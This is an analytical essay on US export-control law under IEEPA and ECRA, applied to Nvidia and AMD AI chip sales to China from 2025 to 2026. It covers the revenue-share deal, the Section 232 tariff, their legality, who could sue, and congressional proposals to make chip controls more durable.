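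Harrell was therefore wrong in 2019 to assume that IEEPA included a tariff power, but the ruling leaves intact his view that the law "almost certainly" let Trump order American companies out of China. The majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the law allows, and it declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. In effect, the Court made the change that Harrell once advised Congress against, removing the milder tool and leaving the harsher ones. A president can still impose tariffs on Chinese telecoms equipment under other trade laws, but only by doing the "laborious and hard work" those laws require, as Harrell told a Carnegie Endowment (2025) interviewer before the ruling.

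### How ECRA differs

Export controls used to depend on IEEPA too, because the Cold War law behind them lapsed several times and presidents kept the rules in force by declaring emergencies. Congress ended that arrangement in 2018 with ECRA, which has no expiry date and requires neither an emergency declaration nor yearly renewal.

Under ECRA the government can control commercial goods, software and technology when they leave the United States, when someone ships them from one foreign country to another, and when they change hands within a foreign country. A separate law covers most weapons. ECRA also lets the government stop Americans from helping certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, even if no American product is involved. Under the act's opening statement of policy, officials should use controls only after fully considering the effect on the US economy,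 and only to the extent necessary for security or foreign policy, but the statement sets no limit on harm to the economy.

BIS uses these powers to issue the Export Administration Regulations, which list controlled items by technical features, such as a chip's processing power, and set out which destinations, buyers and uses require a licence. An exporter applies to BIS, which generally shares the application with the Defense, State and Energy departments. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

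Congress exempted most of BIS's work under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to seek comments before issuing a rule and lets people challenge the rule in court. BIS often asks for comments anyway. It put the October 2022 chip rules into force within weeks and invited comments as it did so. Harrell proposed a similar process for urgent IEEPA regulations, except that BIS had no duty to change anything in response to the comments. ECRA does require notice and comment for one category, controls on what it calls emerging and foundational technologies.

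The same exemption limits what courts can review. A company can argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers, and it can get a hearing if BIS fines it. It generally can't ask a judge to strike down a chip threshold as arbitrary or poorly reasoned. The Treasury has no such exemption for its sanctions, so Tornado Cash users could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Loper Bright interpreted that act, so it may constrain BIS less than the Treasury.

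ECRA therefore gives a president more secure authority than IEEPA does. It also has fewer of the checks Harrell wants, and his reform articles do not propose adding them.

### Which statute for which measure

The chip controls, the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule are all based on ECRA. The last two restrict only the supply of goods, software and technology, so being on the Entity List doesn't, for example, freeze Huawei's money or stop American banks from dealing with it.

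The US government needs IEEPA to freeze a company's assets. According to Harrell, IEEPA was the legal basis for freezes on 17,000 people, companies and government bodies by early 2025. It is also the basis for some technology rules that do not concern exports, including a ban on Chinese internet-connected cars and limits on sending bulk data to China.

Limits on American investment in Chinese AI began under IEEPA as well. Export controls can stop an American company from sending a chip to a Chinese start-up, but they don't stop an American fund from giving it money, contacts and management advice. In August 2023 Biden declared an emergency over such investment, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. They cover semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and they ban some deals and require investors to report others. For AI, the rules ban investment in a Chinese company developing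 a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and generally require a report above 10<sup>23</sup>. They also ban investment in a company developing a model for military use, whatever the model's size.

In December 2025, Congress put the investment limits into statute through the annual defence act, which directed the Treasury to write new regulations and widened the list of technologies and countries. The limits had begun as an emergency measure and became permanent law, as export controls had in 2018. This is close to what Harrell's proposed vote was meant to achieve, since a president acted quickly and Congress later decided whether to continue. The process took more than two years.

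### Would a costly chip control need a vote?

Much depends on the choice of statute, as a hypothetical case (not Harrell's) shows. Suppose the government bans sales of a certain AI chip to China and American companies lose $4 billion a year in sales. That figure is plausible, since Nvidia alone took a charge of about $4.5 billion after Washington restricted its H20 chip in 2025.

If the president imposed the ban under IEEPA, Harrell's 2019 proposal would appear to require a vote within a year, because $4 billion is well above either of his thresholds. But the thresholds refer to the annual "economic impact" on the United States, and lost sales are only one way to measure that. If the companies sold half of the chips to other customers, the net loss would be $2 billion. If only the lost profit on that $2 billion counted, and the companies earned 50 cents on each dollar of sales, the impact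 would be $1 billion. The ban would then not require a vote even under the lower threshold, because a measure has to exceed it. A one-off charge like Nvidia's might not count as an annual cost. Under the 2020 version, Congress would have to vote on the ban unless it had created the optional exemption, whose limit of "several billion dollars" could be above or below $4 billion.

In practice the government would use ECRA. Both of Harrell's proposals amend only IEEPA, so there would be no vote, however large the loss. If Congress adopted either one, a president who expected to lose a vote would have a strong reason to use export controls wherever they would work.

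The two laws arguably warrant different treatment, because Congress created ECRA as a permanent system for controlling technology, while IEEPA is meant for emergencies. BIS also revises its rules often, and a congressional vote on every costly revision could leave companies unsure which rules would survive. These objections apply less to Harrell's reporting requirement, since BIS could publish the goals, costs and results of its chip controls each year without putting any control at risk of lapsing.

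## Keeping a control in force: AI chip sales to China

ECRA lets BIS impose a chip control within weeks and withdraw it just as fast. Since April 2025 the Trump administration has restricted one Nvidia chip, let it be sold again in return for a share of the revenue, and allowed sales of a much more powerful chip. The October 2022 ban on selling China the most advanced American AI chips has stayed in force through a change of president, but the limit on what China may buy below that level has shifted repeatedly.

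### From a ban to a price

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits on sales to China. The chip is poor for training large models, but its very fast memory makes it good for running them. In *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast episode by Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues (2025), Janet Egan of CNAS argued that this strength had become more important. Newer "reasoning" models do much of their computing while they work out an answer, and developers can use the same capacity to generate training data for the next model. Biden's officials argued over whether to ban the H20 and left office without deciding.

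In April 2025 the Trump administration sent Nvidia a letter saying that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and implied that it would refuse one. Sam Winter-Levy of Carnegie said on the same podcast that the letter came during a trade war, after China had retaliated over critical minerals. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. In August it emerged that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales to China, and Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent.

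On 8 December Trump extended the approach to the H200, this time for 25 per cent. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20 (The Express Tribune, 2025). An unnamed source in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) said Trump had concluded that the sale carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance.

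Two measures put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. A BIS rule replaced the usual presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed. A presidential proclamation imposed a 25 per cent import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

*U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) details the BIS rule's many conditions. The seller must show that American customers won't wait longer for their orders. Under a licence, it can send China at most half the computing power it has shipped to American customers in the same chip, so a company that had sold a million H200s at home could send at most 500,000. Chinese buyers must screen their own users, and an independent laboratory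 in the United States must test the chips before export. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the testing requirement brings them into the United States, where customs can collect the tariff.

### Harrell's objections

Within days of the August deal, Harrell said in an NPR interview, published as WUGA's *A look at the deal to allow Nvidia chip sales to China*, that the government had traditionally issued export licences free or for a few thousand dollars. On the Lawfare podcast, the closest parallel he offered was the State Department's registration charge for arms exporters, about $4,000 a year, which covers the cost of reading their paperwork. He knew of no earlier case in which the government took a percentage of sales.

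Harrell worried most about the effect on licensing. Officials are supposed to consider whether a sale would harm national security, but if approval also brings in money, they have a reason to approve a sale they might otherwise refuse. The payment also doesn't reduce the risk, since a chip is just as useful to a Chinese laboratory whether or not Nvidia has paid 15 per cent. He suggested selling only older chips, degrading them further or strictly limiting who could use them.

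Harrell thought the H20 posed a security risk because it was better than anything China could make. But he believed Trump had accepted the opposing argument, that the chip was old and it was better to keep China dependent on American technology, and had then seen a chance to collect some revenue. TBPN Digest's *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025), a summary of a third interview, adds his point that a levy undermines the aim of keeping China dependent by making American chips more expensive than Huawei's. That is true only if Nvidia passes the cost on. On the podcast, Harrell noted that H20s were cheap to produce by then, so Nvidia could absorb the payment and still make a large profit. The conflict of interest would remain whether or not Nvidia passed the cost on.

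The January rule includes limits on users, one of the safeguards Harrell had wanted, but it also comes with a larger charge. He seems not to have commented publicly on the H200 arrangement or on the chip bills in Congress, so applying his views to them requires inference.

### What the two charges cost

Under the August deal, Nvidia would owe $15 million on a $100 million chip sale to a Chinese company if the 15 per cent applied to gross revenue. Harrell pointed out that nobody outside the deal knew whether it did.

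The 25 per cent tariff applies to the value of the chips when they enter the United States, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. If chips sold for $100 million enter at that value, the duty is $25 million. If they enter at $60 million, the duty is $15 million, the same as the revenue share. At any lower value, the tariff costs less than the revenue share.

The tariff is also riskier for the company because the duty is due when the chips arrive, while a revenue share is due only after a sale. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that importers can't reclaim the duty when they re-export the chips. If Chinese customs then turned the shipment away, the company could have paid $25 million in duty without making a sale.

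### Are the charges legal?

ECRA provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. If a percentage of revenue is a fee, and the government demanded it in return for the licence, BIS had no power to make the August deal. Harrell thought the deal was probably illegal on this ground, but he stressed that the terms were not public. Nvidia might, for example, have promised to invest in American factories rather than pay the government.

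Trump's own account makes it hard to believe that Nvidia offered the money voluntarily, which would arguably mean the government "charged" nothing. He described haggling over the percentage, and *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) quotes him as wanting Nvidia's chief executive to "pay us as a country something" if Trump allowed the sales.

The tariff may be an export license fee, but it looks less like one because Customs collects it under a different statute and the BIS rule never mentions it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it debatable whether this avoids the fee ban, because no court appears to have interpreted the words "in connection with". Opponents can point out that the tariff and the licensing rule arrived together and cover much the same chips.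 CNAS (2026) found only two chips that fall under both, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Defenders can reply that the tariff might also apply to some chips for domestic use, and that it would not apply to a chip made in the United States and sold to China.

Section 232 raises a separate problem. It clearly allows tariffs, as the Supreme Court noted when it struck down Trump's IEEPA tariffs, but only to "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten security. The proclamation cites American dependence on foreign chips but exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and the public sector, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that companies import for testing required by BIS. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see this as adjusting imports in order to impose tariffs, when the law permits only the reverse. Defenders could answer that the tariff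 encourages companies to make export chips in the United States, and that courts have usually deferred to presidents on such matters.

The 15 per cent deal also faces an obstacle in the Constitution, whose Export Clause says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Harrell saw two defences. The H20s went to China from Taiwan, not from an American state, and the chip design that Nvidia had sent out of the United States is arguably not an "article". He still thought a challenger could probably win.

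The first defence doesn't work for the H200, which has to be shipped from the United States. The government can say instead that it is taxing an import. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on marine insurance for export cargoes, because they directly burdened exporting, but has upheld a general income tax that exporters paid along with everyone else. A tariff that only sellers to China pay looks more like the insurance tax. The government may also charge exporters for services, but the charge has to reasonably match their use of them, and a quarter of a chip's value has little to do with the cost of a laboratory test.

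By moving the charge to customs, the administration strengthened its position under ECRA and weakened it under the Export Clause.

### Who could sue

A court may never decide any of this. Nvidia would rather keep 85 per cent of its Chinese revenue than lose it all, and if it won a lawsuit against the charge, the government could refuse the licences. Harrell thought a plaintiff would probably have to be a similar company that had applied for a licence and been told to pay. He expected a lawsuit only if the government began charging exporters more widely.

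Vivian Dong, of the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, thinks many more parties could sue. She argues that Trump granted the licences because of the payments, so anyone harmed by the licences can challenge the payments. That could include rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers and American buyers who have to wait longer for chips.

Harrell's reading of Trump's motives would undercut her argument. If Trump had already decided that the sales were safe, he might have granted the licences without the money, and the payments would not have caused the harm. Dong's suggestion that states could sue avoids this problem, because the charge itself reduces the Nvidia profits that states such as California tax. The Congressional Research Service reports only one lawsuit, a much more modest one in which two Nvidia shareholders asked a Delaware court in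 January 2026 for access to company records.

### The dispute of November 2026

The H200 decision had little effect at first. Beijing reportedly told Chinese companies that it would block imports except in special cases such as academic research. In late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

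By 11 May, BIS had nevertheless cleared 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his powers under ECRA to release the figures on 19 November, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military, though Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

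Not every approval leads to a sale. Nvidia said that it had made only "limited shipments", all authorised, and had since stopped shipping. A BIS spokesperson defended the approvals by pointing to the security conditions in the January rule.

By then Nvidia was already in trouble over chips that did not need that approval. Chinese companies could legally rent computing power from data centres abroad. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities were investigating over the possible diversion of restricted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and five days later the board took direct control of export compliance.

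The scandal exposed a dispute inside the administration. *Scoop*, an Axios report (Caputo and Curi, 2026), cites sources who say that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

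On 16 November BIS issued a rule on remote access that requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China "a significant volume of computing power". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, a National Review post, quotes an unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), reports that the rule took effect immediately, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives 90 days.

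Officials then gave different signals about what would come next. On 20 November Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Nine days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that controls would be "tightened up" if investigators confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). The statements are compatible, since Bessent was discussing older chips and Hassett's promise was conditional, but a company planning next year's sales would learn little from them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026) reports that Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks tighter limits have become more likely.

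### What makes a control last

Harrell argues that controls should have a clear security purpose, in his general advice and in his criticism of the 15 per cent deal. The H20 restriction shows why. The administration imposed it during a round of a trade dispute and lifted it three months later, and accounts conflict on whether the reversal was part of the trade talks. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the next control would also be negotiable.

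The chip controls have had a firm basis in statute throughout. ECRA doesn't expire and gives courts little to review, which lets BIS loosen a rule as easily as tighten it. For a control to survive a change of mind in the executive branch, Congress would have to write the restriction into law, or at least take part in decisions to relax it. Harrell has argued for congressional votes only on IEEPA measures, so extending the idea to chips is an inference.

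On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips much as it can block arms sales, according to Lawfare. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years. The White House's AI adviser criticised the bill. The House has passed a separate bill to bring remote access under export controls.

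If Congress has to pass a law to stop a sale, opponents face the same veto problem as critics of an IEEPA measure. The Congressional Research Service describes H.R. 6875 as barring any licence for certain chips unless Congress passes a resolution approving it. That would protect a control far better. It would also reverse Harrell's IEEPA proposal by requiring the president to win a vote to relax a restriction rather than to keep it in place.

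Harrell also argues for allied rules. Egan worried, among other things, that under the August deal Washington was taking a cut of its own companies' sales to China after asking the Netherlands and Japan to give up such sales for security. A Senate bill would compel allies to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* suggests that compulsion has a poor record. It examines CoCom, the Western system for controlling technology exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's control lists grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, even though conditions for cooperation were better than they are now.

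The need for steady enforcement is more an inference from the Megaspeed case than a theme of Harrell's. Commerce was investigating a suspected route around the controls more than two years after they began, and it took a scandal to produce a rule. The Chip Security Act, another bill in Congress, is meant to stop the illegal diversion of chips. Egan thinks it is already practical to check a chip's location by timing its signals to a trusted server nearby. These checks would show investigators where to look, but they would not help with chips that BIS had approved for China.

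### The case for changing course

There are good reasons not to fix chip limits too firmly. Chips age quickly, so a limit that once protected an American lead can end up protecting Huawei's market. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler as saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Companies also design around fixed limits, and a regulator who needs an act of Congress to respond will be late. William Reinsch, in CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, recalls that after the United States put tariffs on Japanese motorcycles with engines over 700cc in 1983, 695cc models appeared within months.

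Harrell's own work supports some flexibility. He has warned that leaders who oversell sanctions find it hard to abandon them after they fail, as with Cuba. His 2020 proposal would let IEEPA measures lapse unless Congress voted to keep them. A similar rule for chip controls would have ended the H20 restriction without anyone deciding to end it.

The better test of a change is whether the government can give a security reason for it that others can check. Huawei's progress was such a reason for the H200 decision, but that reason needed more scrutiny than it got. Winter-Levy cited the administration's own estimate in 2025 that Huawei could make about 200,000 AI chips a year. BIS had approved 879,868 chips by May 2026, more than four years of Huawei's output at that rate. Huawei may have matched the H200's performance in some systems, but by that estimate it could not have supplied as many chips.
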